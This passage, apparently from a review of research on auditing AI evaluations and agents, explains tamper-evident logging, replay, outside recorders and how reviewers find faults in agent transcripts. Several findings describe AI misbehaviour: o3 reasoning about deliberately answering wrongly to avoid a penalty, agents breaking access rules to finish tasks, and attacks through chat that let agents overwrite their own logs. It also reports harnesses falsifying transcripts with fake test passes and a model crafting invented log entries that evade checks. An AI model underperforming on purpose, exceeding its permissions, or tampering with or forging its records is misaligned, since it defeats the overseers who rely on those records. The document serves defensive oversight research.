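None of this work shows that investigators reach better conclusions with one schema than with another. Ojewale and colleagues show that their logging requires few changes to existing code, and call for studies of how auditors and regulators use the records.

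### A model's written reasoning

The schemas differ on whether to record the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves this text out because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. *AgentAudit* keeps it when it is available, and Kirgis and colleagues consider it especially important because signs of a model's intent often appear there before any action.

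In reported tests, OpenAI's model o3 wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because performing too well would bring a penalty. Without this text, the wrong answers could have been mistaken for a lack of ability. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Only its reasoning showed this, because its final answer was the same as that of a model that had never considered underperforming.

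This is a strong argument for keeping the reasoning in evaluation logs, since the tests are partly meant to find hidden ability. The objections in *Agent Flight Recorder* are mostly about whether testers can obtain, compare and lawfully keep the reasoning text. They are good reasons not to make the rest of the log depend on that text.

However, the reasoning is also an output of the model, and it may leave out what determined the answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and others on unfaithful explanations, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In the museum example, the assistant might write that it gave a long answer because the visitor wanted detail, when the word "plan" had triggered the length. A tester could check by running many pairs of questions that differ only in that word. If the answers are long with "plan" and short without it, the word matters,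 even if the written reasoning gives a different cause. If the word makes no difference, the tester can rule it out, but the model's own explanation could still be wrong.

The same caution applies to judges and selectors. An investigator can recompute a selection from a complete record if a formula made it, as in CART. When a model makes the selection, as in the sleep system, the logged reason is the model's own account, which an investigator can compare with the available options but cannot use to derive the decision.

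### Running a recorded test again

Exact replay means repeating a recorded step and getting the same output. It is easiest when the judge or selection rule is an ordinary program, like the word counter, because the same input always gives the same result. Replaying a language model's response is harder because the model generates its text through a long series of random choices.

At each step, the model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z_i$. Software then turns the scores into probabilities

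$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, and a random number decides which token comes next. Suppose "first" has a probability of 0.62 and "then" has 0.38. The software picks "first" if the random number is below 0.62. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, so the same model with the same input, settings and seed should make the same choices.

A tester who holds a copy of the model can often achieve this, but not always. Computers round numbers when they add them, and the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions, which may change with the hardware, the software version or the number of requests the machine handles at once. If the random number falls almost exactly on 0.62, a tiny rounding difference can change "first" to "then", and everything after that word may come out differently. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance of such a change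 at each token, the chance of at least one in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1 in 100,000, for example, a 50-token answer has a 0.05% chance of changing when rerun, but an agent's 200,000-token run has an 86% chance. For long runs, the log should therefore include the hardware and software versions, and the tester should still keep the original output rather than count on reproducing it.

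Agents add another difficulty because they act on things that change. A website that an agent read in March may have different contents in June. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* lists mock replay among the uses of its records, where the software usually gives the agent stored tool results instead of calling the real tools. Using stored results also prevents a rerun from repeating a harmful action. Mock replay fails once the agent makes a request it did not make the first time, because the log has no result to return.

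The tester has much less control over a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers. The provider may change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing its name, and may eventually withdraw it. A score for a hosted model therefore records only how the service under that name responded on a certain day. Suppose the museum's assistant uses a hosted model and breaks the word limit in 9 of 20 attempts in March and 2 of 20 in June. The difference is probably too large to be chance, so something has likely changed, but the tester cannot tell from the two results whether it was the model or something around it, such as its hidden instructions or filters.

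A response stored in March does not change, so a tester can score it again with a corrected judge. If the judge is itself a hosted model, though, the new score also depends on the date it was made, and it may differ from the old one because the hosted model changed rather than because of the correction.

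## How to show that a log is intact and complete

A reviewer who opens the museum log a month later needs to know whether anyone has changed the records and whether the system recorded everything that happened. Cryptography works well for detecting changes to the records but is almost no help in detecting events that were never recorded.

Hardware can also protect a log from changes. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* mentions write-once drives and printers that put each record on paper immediately. Operators who can't use such hardware can use cryptographic software, which makes changes detectable but does not prevent them.

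### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If $e_i$ is entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data, then

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

with a fixed starting value $h_0$. Suppose the museum's log has four entries, and someone wants to hide the fact that the answer to P2 broke the 50-word limit. He changes its length from 64 words to 46. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

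| Entry | Content | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P1: 38 words | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | P2: 64 words, changed to 46 | 40b9 | d2f6 |
| 3 | P3: 31 words | 915a | 0e83 |
| 4 | P4: 45 words | c3d7 | 68fb |

A checker who recomputes the second hash gets d2f6 instead of 40b9. If the editor replaces that hash too, the third no longer matches, because 915a depended on 40b9. He has to replace the third and fourth hashes as well.

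Replacing the hashes is easy because the hash function is public and a computer can recompute millions of entries quickly. Once the editor has replaced all three, the log passes every check except a comparison with c3d7, the original final hash. A hash chain thus reduces the problem of protecting a whole log to protecting one short value, which someone still has to keep where the editor can't change it.

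The chain also fails to reveal a missing end. If the editor deletes entry 4 and its hash, the first three entries still match.

### Evolving keys and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) makes it harder to rewrite a log undetected. The logging machine uses a secret key to compute a short tag for each entry, and nobody can compute a valid tag without the key. But the key is stored on that machine, so an intruder who takes over the machine can forge tags for old entries.

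Bellare and Yee began working on this problem in 1997. Their solution, which Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, develop in general form, is to change the key constantly. In a simple version, the machine uses a new key for each entry:

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}(K_i, e_i), \qquad K_{i+1} = G(K_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the tag, and $G$ is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The machine erases each key after using it. An intruder who arrives after entry 4 finds only $K_5$. He can't work backwards to $K_2$, so he can't make a valid tag for an altered entry 2. A verifier who kept $K_1$ safe can compute every later key and check all the tags. This property, called forward integrity, protects only entries written before a break-in, since the intruder can use $K_5$ to tag whatever he likes afterwards.

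The attacker can still cut off the end of the log. He lacks the keys to write replacements for entries 3 and 4, but he can delete them and leave the log ending at entry 2. The verifier will notice only if she knows that the system was still running after entry 2.

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of detecting tampering that takes little computation and also makes entries logged before a break-in unreadable to the intruder. This would suit evaluation logs, whose prompts and responses may themselves be dangerous.

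With a MAC, anyone who holds $K_1$ can forge entries as well as verify them, so a tester who gave the key to a regulator would also let the regulator rewrite the log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) shows how to use digital signatures to separate the creation of a log from its verification. The logging machine signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign.

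Neither method stops an operator who keeps the first secret key from rewriting the whole log with valid tags or signatures.

### Merkle trees

A reviewer who wants to check an early entry against a chain's latest hash has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. The example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* has four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. Hashing A and B together gives C, hashing D and F together gives G, and hashing C and G together gives the top hash. A change to any record changes the top hash.

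To prove that record 2 is in the log, the operator supplies the record itself and two hashes, A and G. The reviewer hashes the record to get B, combines A and B to get C, and combines C and G. If the result equals the top hash she already has, the record is genuine. She needs one hash per level, so doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For a million records,

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

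so about 20 hashes are enough. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes. The reviewer doesn't need to see any of the other 999,999 records, which is valuable when they contain dangerous text.

A reviewer also needs to know that no earlier entries have been changed or removed since her last visit. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) therefore require a logger to prove both that individual events are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier views of it. If a reviewer kept the top hash from when the log had 1,000 entries, she can ask for a short proof that those entries are unchanged when it has 5,000. In slides on the work, they report speeds of more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second. Their scheme depends on auditors asking for the proofs.

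The table shows which problems each method would reveal.

| Problem | Hash chain | Evolving keys | Signatures | Merkle tree | Any of these, with outside copies of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits an old entry | Only if he leaves later hashes alone | Yes | Only if he lacks the signing key | Only if he leaves the other hashes alone | Yes, up to the last copy |
| Someone deletes the latest entries | No | Not if the log simply ends there | No | No | Yes, up to the last copy |
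| Whoever holds the keys rewrites everything | No (no keys needed) | No | No | No (no keys needed) | Yes, up to the last copy |
| The source supplied false data | No | No | No | No | No |
| The system never recorded an event | No | No | No | No | No |

### Outside copies of the latest hash

Suppose a testing company sends its latest hash to the model's developer after every 100 entries. After entry 250, an employee removes entry 180. He can rebuild the log from that point, but the hash at entry 200 will no longer match the developer's copy. Deleting everything after entry 150 would fail for the same reason. He can still change or delete entries 201 to 250 undetected, so sending the hash more often would reduce the number of entries he can alter.

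Outside copies of the log's hash also reveal whether an operator has shown different people different versions of the log. Each version can be internally consistent, but two different versions can't both match the same hash. A hash can verify the log's contents but can't restore them if someone destroys the log.

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines most of these methods in a working system. It gives each event record the hash of the previous one and groups the records into batches, usually of 100. Each batch forms a Merkle tree with top hash $M_t$, and the system links the batches by computing

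$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

It then posts $R_t$ to a public blockchain, a shared database run by many computers that no single party can change without being noticed. The full text stays elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

To test the system, the researchers tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions.

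| Tampering | Chain alone | Chain and Merkle batches | With outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap the order of events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last event because no later record held its hash. The test produced no false alarms. These results mostly follow from the mathematics, so the test shows that the code works but doesn't measure how well the system would resist a determined attacker. The Merkle result for the last event assumes that the batch's stored hashes survive. If an intruder cuts off the end of the log, the operator needs a copy kept on another machine.

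The full system adds very little delay, raising the median time to write a log entry from 20.3 microseconds (millionths of a second) with plain logging to 47.6. The size of an entry rises from 272 to 512 bytes. The paper's abstract says the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are the totals. The actual increases are about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per entry, or 24 megabytes of extra storage for 100,000 events. About one event in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the system prepared a blockchain transaction whenever a batch closed, though it could do this in the background.

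The price depends on how often and where the system posts a hash. The researchers measured the computing charge for 100 transactions on a test network and projected costs from assumed prices. The figures are for 100,000 events, and the second column assumes one event per second.

| Events per copy | Longest unprotected period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
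| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Most evaluation teams probably don't need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* itself concludes that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. A testing company and a developer usually have a contract, so they can agree in advance on who will hold the hashes. A blockchain makes more sense for parties who have no such agreement and later have a dispute. The paper did not test the simpler options against its own system.

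### Keeping the recorder away from the agent

An agent that can run commands on a computer can often change any file its user account can change. If the log is one of those files, the agent can edit it.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) found that most of the general-purpose agents it studied keep a simple log file that tools can overwrite. The researchers tested attacks on four popular agents. Their attack on the log files required only messages sent through the agents' normal chat channels, with no malicious add-ons, and it succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but failed against Nanobot. IronClaw is a version designed for security, so designing for security did not guarantee a protected log. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries and mostly used the recommended default settings, so the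 result shows that tampering is possible but not how often it would succeed.

Pirch and colleagues judged their own attacks by watching each agent from the kernel, the core of the operating system, instead of relying on the agents' accounts. They did this because an agent might undo the effects of an action before anyone looked. Evaluators have the same reason to record from outside the agent. Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the program running the agent be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or tamper-evident.

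The harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, usually writes the transcript as well. It can produce a false or incomplete record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an outsider could check such a transcript without trusting the harness that wrote it.

### How many agent frameworks keep a checkable record

Dai and colleagues inspected the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, fixing the exact version of each. They used three grades.

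- **Present:** the framework keeps a tamper-evident record that an outsider can check against something the harness did not write.
- **Partial:** the framework keeps an append-only audit log, but an outsider has to trust the harness that wrote it.
- **Absent:** the framework has no such record, or it rewrites past entries in normal operation.

None of the sixteen had a checkable record. Three earned partial credit, and the other thirteen earned none. Of the three, cline and moatless-tools keep append-only audit logs, and deepseek-harness adds a checksum that it computes itself.

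A language model graded each framework three times without being given the expected answer, and the majority verdict became the grade. It had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company repeated the grading and gave the same grade to fifteen of the sixteen frameworks. It gave the other one, aider, partial credit instead of none. Neither model found a checkable record in any framework.

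The human check was weaker. Two people regraded 33 verdicts on other properties of the frameworks and agreed with the model on 26, or 79%, just short of the 80% the researchers had required in advance. Their sample included no verdicts on tamper-evident records, so the main finding relies on two models' verdicts, though anyone can look up the quoted code. The count of zero is probably more reliable than the exact split between partial and absent.

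The sample also limits how far the finding applies to AI evaluations. It consists mainly of coding agents with public source code and excludes closed-source products such as Claude Code. Three of the frameworks belong to one family, and four had seen almost no development in the previous year. The study graded the software as published, but an operator can add an outside recorder, as Dai and colleagues did. The result suggests that an evaluation team can't expect its agent software to produce a checkable record by default, but it doesn't show what AI companies have built for internal use.

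### When an intact log is false

Dai and colleagues also showed that a hash chain can verify even when the record is false. They added a hash chain to aider and made aider falsify its transcript as it ran. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

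Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the whole reply and asked for another, but left both the reply and the rejection out of its transcript. It did the same when a call had an argument it didn't accept. In one set of 28 runs, every transcript looked complete, but 19 of them were missing tool calls, 37 of the model's 412 in total.

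Careful reading is a poor way to find altered records. In one study, researchers changed one place in each of 115 records and mixed in the originals. Of three AI readers, the one best at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A human panel, with three people per record deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until they were hard to spot, so cruder changes would probably be easier to find.

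Two programs outside the harness kept a second record to check the harness's transcript. One was a proxy that all the model's traffic had to pass through, and it saved every request and reply. The other logged the processes that ran and the files that changed. Software then compared this record with the transcript. Anything only in the outside record was an omission from the transcript, and anything only in the transcript was a fabrication or an altered entry.

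In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before they produced the records. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with the planned exceptions in place. Most of these flags concerned a run's final tool result, which never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. More exceptions cut the false alarms to one, but the researchers added them after seeing the records. A team that adopts this method should expect to adjust it for each type of log.

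The researchers then gave an AI model the rules and the outside record and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the rules checked only whether the sentence had appeared before. A stricter version of the rules, which let each genuine sentence count only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from cline.

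Both outside recorders were necessary. In another experiment, a modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the transcript received it, so the model's traffic contained the same false result. The operating system had also logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

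### Finding events that nobody recorded

*Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee completeness. If an operator removes a whole batch, the gap is detectable because the next batch's hash refers to the missing one, but an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no sign in the log.

The most direct remedy is to make the recorder impossible to bypass. This applies the reference monitor's second requirement, that it check every request, to recording. In the strictest test by Dai and colleagues, the harness had no network connection except through the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The harness could not write to the outside record, and the recorder's own account could add entries but not change or delete them. *Agent Flight Recorder* also proposes, but does not implement, running the recorder on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders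 which program it is running.

Records that other people keep for their own purposes can expose remaining gaps.

| Independent record | Gap it can expose | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network gateway | A connection with no matching log entry | The content, if encrypted; actions inside the test machine |
| Sign-in system | An account in use when the log shows no activity | What the person did after signing in |
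| Model provider's bill | More calls or text than the log contains | What the prompts said; models that the operator runs itself |
| Model provider's stored copies | Missing or altered prompts and responses | Calls that the provider did not keep |

Suppose an evaluation log shows 9,400 calls to a hosted model in March, while the provider's bill shows 10,000. Investigators first check for innocent causes, such as automatic retries, calls to judges that the team logs elsewhere, and different time zones. If these explain 550 of the 600 missing calls, 50 remain. The network gateway's records show that the test machine made all 50 between 2 and 3 a.m., and the sign-in records show that only one account was active then. The investigators now know when the calls took place and which account to ask about, but they still need the provider's copies to read the prompts.

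Matching totals would not prove the log is complete, because someone could delete 50 entries and insert 50 invented ones, leaving the total at 10,000. Investigators should therefore match individual calls by their identifiers where they can. The records also have to be independent in practice. If one administrator controls the log, the gateway and the sign-in system, he can alter all three to agree, and the provider's records are the only ones he cannot alter.

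Dai and colleagues tested the last row of the table. They retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 runs, and every copy exactly matched their own outside record. But when they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. So a missing provider copy is not good evidence that someone invented the call. They did not test bills or sign-in records, so the case for those rests only on reasoning.

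A team can also test its recorder by making known calls and checking that they all appear in the log. The test calls need to include unusual cases, such as simultaneous calls, invalid arguments and runs that stop halfway. In the runs described above, SWE-agent's transcripts lacked 9% of the model's tool calls. SWE-agent lost calls mainly when the model sent several together, so 30 ordinary calls sent one at a time would all have appeared in the log. If it had lost calls at random at the same rate, those 30 calls would have had a 94% chance ($1 - 0.91^{30}$) of exposing the fault.

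## Experiments on reviewing logs and deterring misuse

Even a complete and unaltered log is useful only if a reviewer finds the important events in it. How well reviewers do this depends mainly on what they are looking for. Software can quickly check a log against a written rule, such as a list of the files an agent may open. Working out where a long run went wrong is much harder when no rule covers the mistake, and harder still when the relevant records are a tiny share of the log.

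### Checking a log against written rules

An agent can reach a correct answer through steps it had no permission to take. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for finding such runs, with 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, health care and software engineering. Each task is harmless, but the agent can reach tools and records it is forbidden to use. When several agents share a task, rules also limit what they may tell each other.

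The evidence came from channels that the agents could neither see nor change. During a run, software logged every tool call, every access to a file or record, every message between agents and every change of state. It also saved the state of the environment before and after. Scoring began only after the run ended, when the software loaded the rules it had kept from the agents and compared them with the log. The overall score runs from 0 to 1:

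$$\text{score} = S \times (0.7\,C + 0.15\,V + 0.15\,P)$$

Here $S$ measures compliance with the rules on tools, resources and information, $C$ how much of the task the agent completed, $V$ whether its intermediate actions were valid, and $P$ how well it coped with disturbances such as hidden instructions in a document. Because $S$ multiplies everything else, an agent that completes a task by ignoring the rules scores close to zero. The table covers five of the ten combinations of model and harness, and newer models have since replaced all the models in it.

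| Harness and model | Compliance overall | Compliance on resources | Task completion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| OpenClaw, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Codex, ChatGPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

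The paper's text reports a best overall score of 0.32, but its results table lists 0.41 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Applying the formula to that model's averages gives about 0.415, so the table is probably right.

In all ten combinations, agents complied least with the rules on resources, usually because they used a reasonable tool on the wrong record. Violations rose with the number of actions, and agents that completed more of their tasks tended to break more rules. A reviewer who read only the final answers would have missed most of this.

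The study measured how often agents break rules, however, and not how well reviewers spot violations. Its auditor had an unusually easy job because almost every possible violation had a rule. The 210 tasks came with 11,586 entries on which agent may use which tool and 3,094 rules on resources, and software did the matching. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, handled only the open-ended questions, such as whether an agent's actions made sense. (The same model was one of those under test.)

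An evaluation team could write similar rules for the files, networks and accounts an agent may touch. But software that can check such a rule after a run can usually enforce it during the run. Liu and colleagues let the violations happen so they could count them, and used simulated services with no real user data.

Written rules also can't correct a wrong description of the facts. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built a system that labels responses for use in training. A language model first records attributes of each prompt and response, such as whether the topic is sensitive, whether the user wants a method and whether the response is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn the attributes into a verdict, which anyone can recompute from the record. If the model wrongly marks a harmless cooking question as a request for a dangerous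 method, the rules will produce a verdict that a refusal was justified, and recomputing it will give the same result. To find the error, a reviewer has to check the attributes against the prompt itself.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

For many failures, the reviewer has no rule to match and must reconstruct what happened. Researchers test this by asking for the decisive error, the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of films. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent compared the rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, counting the film just below it instead. The failure became visible at step 19, when the system answered five instead of six.

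Scores on the first benchmarks, in 2025, were poor. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. People marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set models the harder task of finding 841 errors in 148 transcripts and naming the type of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on web research transcripts and 5.0% on coding transcripts, or 11% overall. The coding transcripts averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models could not process them. Accuracy was lower on longer transcripts.

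These scores are now out of date. Deng and colleagues reran the simple methods from 2025 with three newer models (GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max) and compared them with their own method, DeFA. DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each suspicious step got its information and what that step affected, and asks the model which correction would have made the run succeed. The table shows the range of scores across the three models on Who&When and on 300 transcripts from a newer dataset, Who&When Pro.

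| Method | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within 3 steps | Pro, exact step | Pro, within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything, then answer | 15–18% | 61–73% | 68–72% | 89–92% |
| Judge one step at a time | 22–27% | 59–61% | 66–72% | 87–88% |
| Repeatedly halve the transcript | 32–38% | 61–65% | 64–70% | 92–93% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 69–72% | 76–80% | 93–95% |

On Who&When, the choice of method mattered far more than the choice among these three models. *FALAT* (2026), which also traces dependencies between steps, reports that a larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. But it gives higher scores for an unaided model than Deng and colleagues found, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 38.8% on automatically generated systems and 18.9% on hand-built ones. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. FALAT scored 46.0% on the automatically generated systems and 29.1%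 on the hand-built ones, a large difference that an average over the whole dataset hides.

The simplest method rarely names the exact step, but it comes within three steps about as often as DeFA does. The seven steps centered on the model's answer will therefore often include the right one, which may be nearly as useful to a human investigator as an exact answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces another successor benchmark, also scores near misses separately.

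The larger puzzle is why the same models, using the simplest method, find the exact step in about 16% of cases on one dataset and 70% on the other. The datasets differ in how their answers were determined. For Who&When, people read failed runs and judged what had gone wrong. *Who&When Pro* (2026) has 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting an error. It includes only errors that turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the cause of each failure is known.

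One possible explanation is that inserted errors stand out. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found this kind of problem in their own benchmark, *CatchBench*. When they planted faults in real runs, the change left a mark that a trivial check could detect every time. In another part of the benchmark, a rule that looked only at the order of a list found all 510 excessive permissions from one source, with no false alarms.

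The scores on Who&When may also be lower because some of its human answers are debatable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, and that scoring against a single correct step is too rigid. Both explanations for the lower scores could be partly right. Until someone works out how much each contributes, the lower scores are a safer guide to failures that arise naturally. Even on Who&When Pro, DeFA named the right type of error in only 34–41% of cases.

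*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) relies less on human judgement. It continues a failed run many times from different points and estimates how the chance of success changes. In 47 failed coding runs, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. In one run of 51 steps, it was step 12, while the first explicit sign of failure appeared at step 35. Seven of the 47 runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit. An alarm triggered by explicit signs will therefore often come well after the decisive step. The method requires many continuations (248 for the 51-step run), and it would be reckless to use it on an agent that had attacked a real server.

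Waiting for the complete log may not help much. Zhao and colleagues compared methods for telling failed runs from successful ones by their AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On 376 coding runs, the best method scored 0.85 with the finished record, and the best early-warning method averaged 0.82 over four points in the run. On 660 customer service runs, the corresponding scores were 0.67 and 0.65.

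In all these tests, nobody was trying to hide the fault. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors full research records, some of them deliberately corrupted. The auditors did not do significantly better than chance (AUROC 0.59). The best AI models probably did better than the human auditors.

### When bad records are rare

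Benchmarks contain many failures by design, but misuse in a real log is usually rare. Suppose a log has a million records, of which 1,000 are bad. A reviewer, human or AI, catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The reviewer flags 900 bad records and 19,980 harmless ones, for a total of 20,880. Only 4.3% of the flags are right. In general, if $b$ is the share of records that are bad, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

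$$\frac{bc}{bc + (1-b)f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.043$$

If half the records were bad, as in many tests, 98% of the same reviewer's flags would be correct. When bad records are rare, the share of correct flags depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Catching every bad record would raise that share only from 4.3% to 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

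The flags also take time to check. Annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to mark the errors in each TRAIL transcript. At that pace, one person would need six to eight years of full-time work to check 20,880 flags. Confirming a flag should be quicker than marking every error in a transcript, but even at five minutes per flag the job would take about a year.

The table compares ways of organising the review.

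| Review | Flags | Bad records found | Flags that are right | Bad records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 20,880 | 900 | 4.3% | 100 |
| One reviewer reads a random 1% | 209 | 9 | 4.3% | 991 |
| A second reviewer must confirm each flag | 1,210 | 810 | 67% | 190 |
| The same, but the second reviewer repeats 30% of the false alarms | 6,804 | 810 | 12% | 190 |
| Two reviewers read everything, and either can flag | 40,550 | 990 | 2.4% | 10 |

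Random sampling reduces the work of review but doesn't make the flags more reliable. It is a poor way to find a single dangerous event, which would have a 0.9% chance of being both sampled and flagged. It is better at detecting repeated misuse, since someone responsible for 100 bad records has about a 60% chance of having at least one flagged. Sampling can also show how common a problem is. If people examine 10,000 random records carefully and find 10 bad ones, the whole log probably contains between 500 and 1,800 bad records. Such estimates can be useful even if some individual verdicts are wrong. In the original Who&When study, Zhang and colleagues found that aggregate results were steadier than verdicts on single cases, but an accusation against one employee depends on a single case.

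The sample has to include records that the software failed to process. Lyu and Rahmani's model produced unusable output for 8 of 200 prompts, and all of them were harmful prompts about self-harm. A sample drawn only from the other 192 would have missed some of the prompts that most needed review.

Measuring how much a reviewer misses is harder. In the example log, 100 of the 979,120 unflagged records are bad, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one bad record. Planting known bad records and counting how many the reviewer flags takes less work, but planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, as Zhao and colleagues' experience shows.

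Ranking lets reviewers use their limited time to read the most suspicious records. If a team can read 2,000 records, a random sample will include about two bad ones. A good suspicion score might put 600 bad ones (30%) in the top 2,000. The other 400 bad records would remain unread, and someone who knows what raises the score could keep their records below the cut-off. Reviewing some randomly chosen records as well makes this riskier.

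Anthropic similarly narrowed its search of contractors' conversations by setting aside flagged transcripts that came from its own teams or from red teaming. This saved a great deal of reading, but it would also set aside the transcripts of any insider who misused the models while testing them.

A second review helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree raises the share of flags that are correct from 4.3% to 67%, but 90 more cases are missed. If the second reviewer repeats even 30% of the first one's false alarms, that share rises only to 12%. Two AI models may well make the same mistakes. Zhao and colleagues warn that models from different companies can agree because they have common preferences. A second reviewer who works from other evidence, such as network records, is more likely to make different errors.

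By contrast, letting either reviewer raise a flag finds nearly all the bad records but roughly doubles the number of flags. This approach makes sense when one missed record could be catastrophic and the log is small enough for people to check everything flagged.

### A hospital trial of email warnings

The best experiment on deterring misuse took place at a large academic medical centre. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees whom the centre's monitoring system flagged between January and July 2018 for opening a patient's records without permission when they were not treating that patient. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to be warned by email on the night they were flagged. These employees were told that they had opened a patient's record without a known work-related purpose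 and that unauthorised access violates privacy. The other 225 received no email.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

That is about one fewer repeat offender for every 2.6 warnings. The article calls the trial "nonrandomized", even though its methods section says the researchers selected the warned group at random. The same section describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another paper. These errors call for some caution about the details, but the choice of test can't explain a difference this large.

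The treatment was a prompt personal warning. The hospital monitored both groups and disciplined nobody until the trial ended, so the result doesn't measure the effect of logging by itself, which would require a comparison with staff whose access wasn't logged. Two in five of the unwarned group committed another violation, so monitoring without a visible response left plenty of misuse. In terms of deterrence theory, the email probably convinced people that the hospital would notice the next violation.

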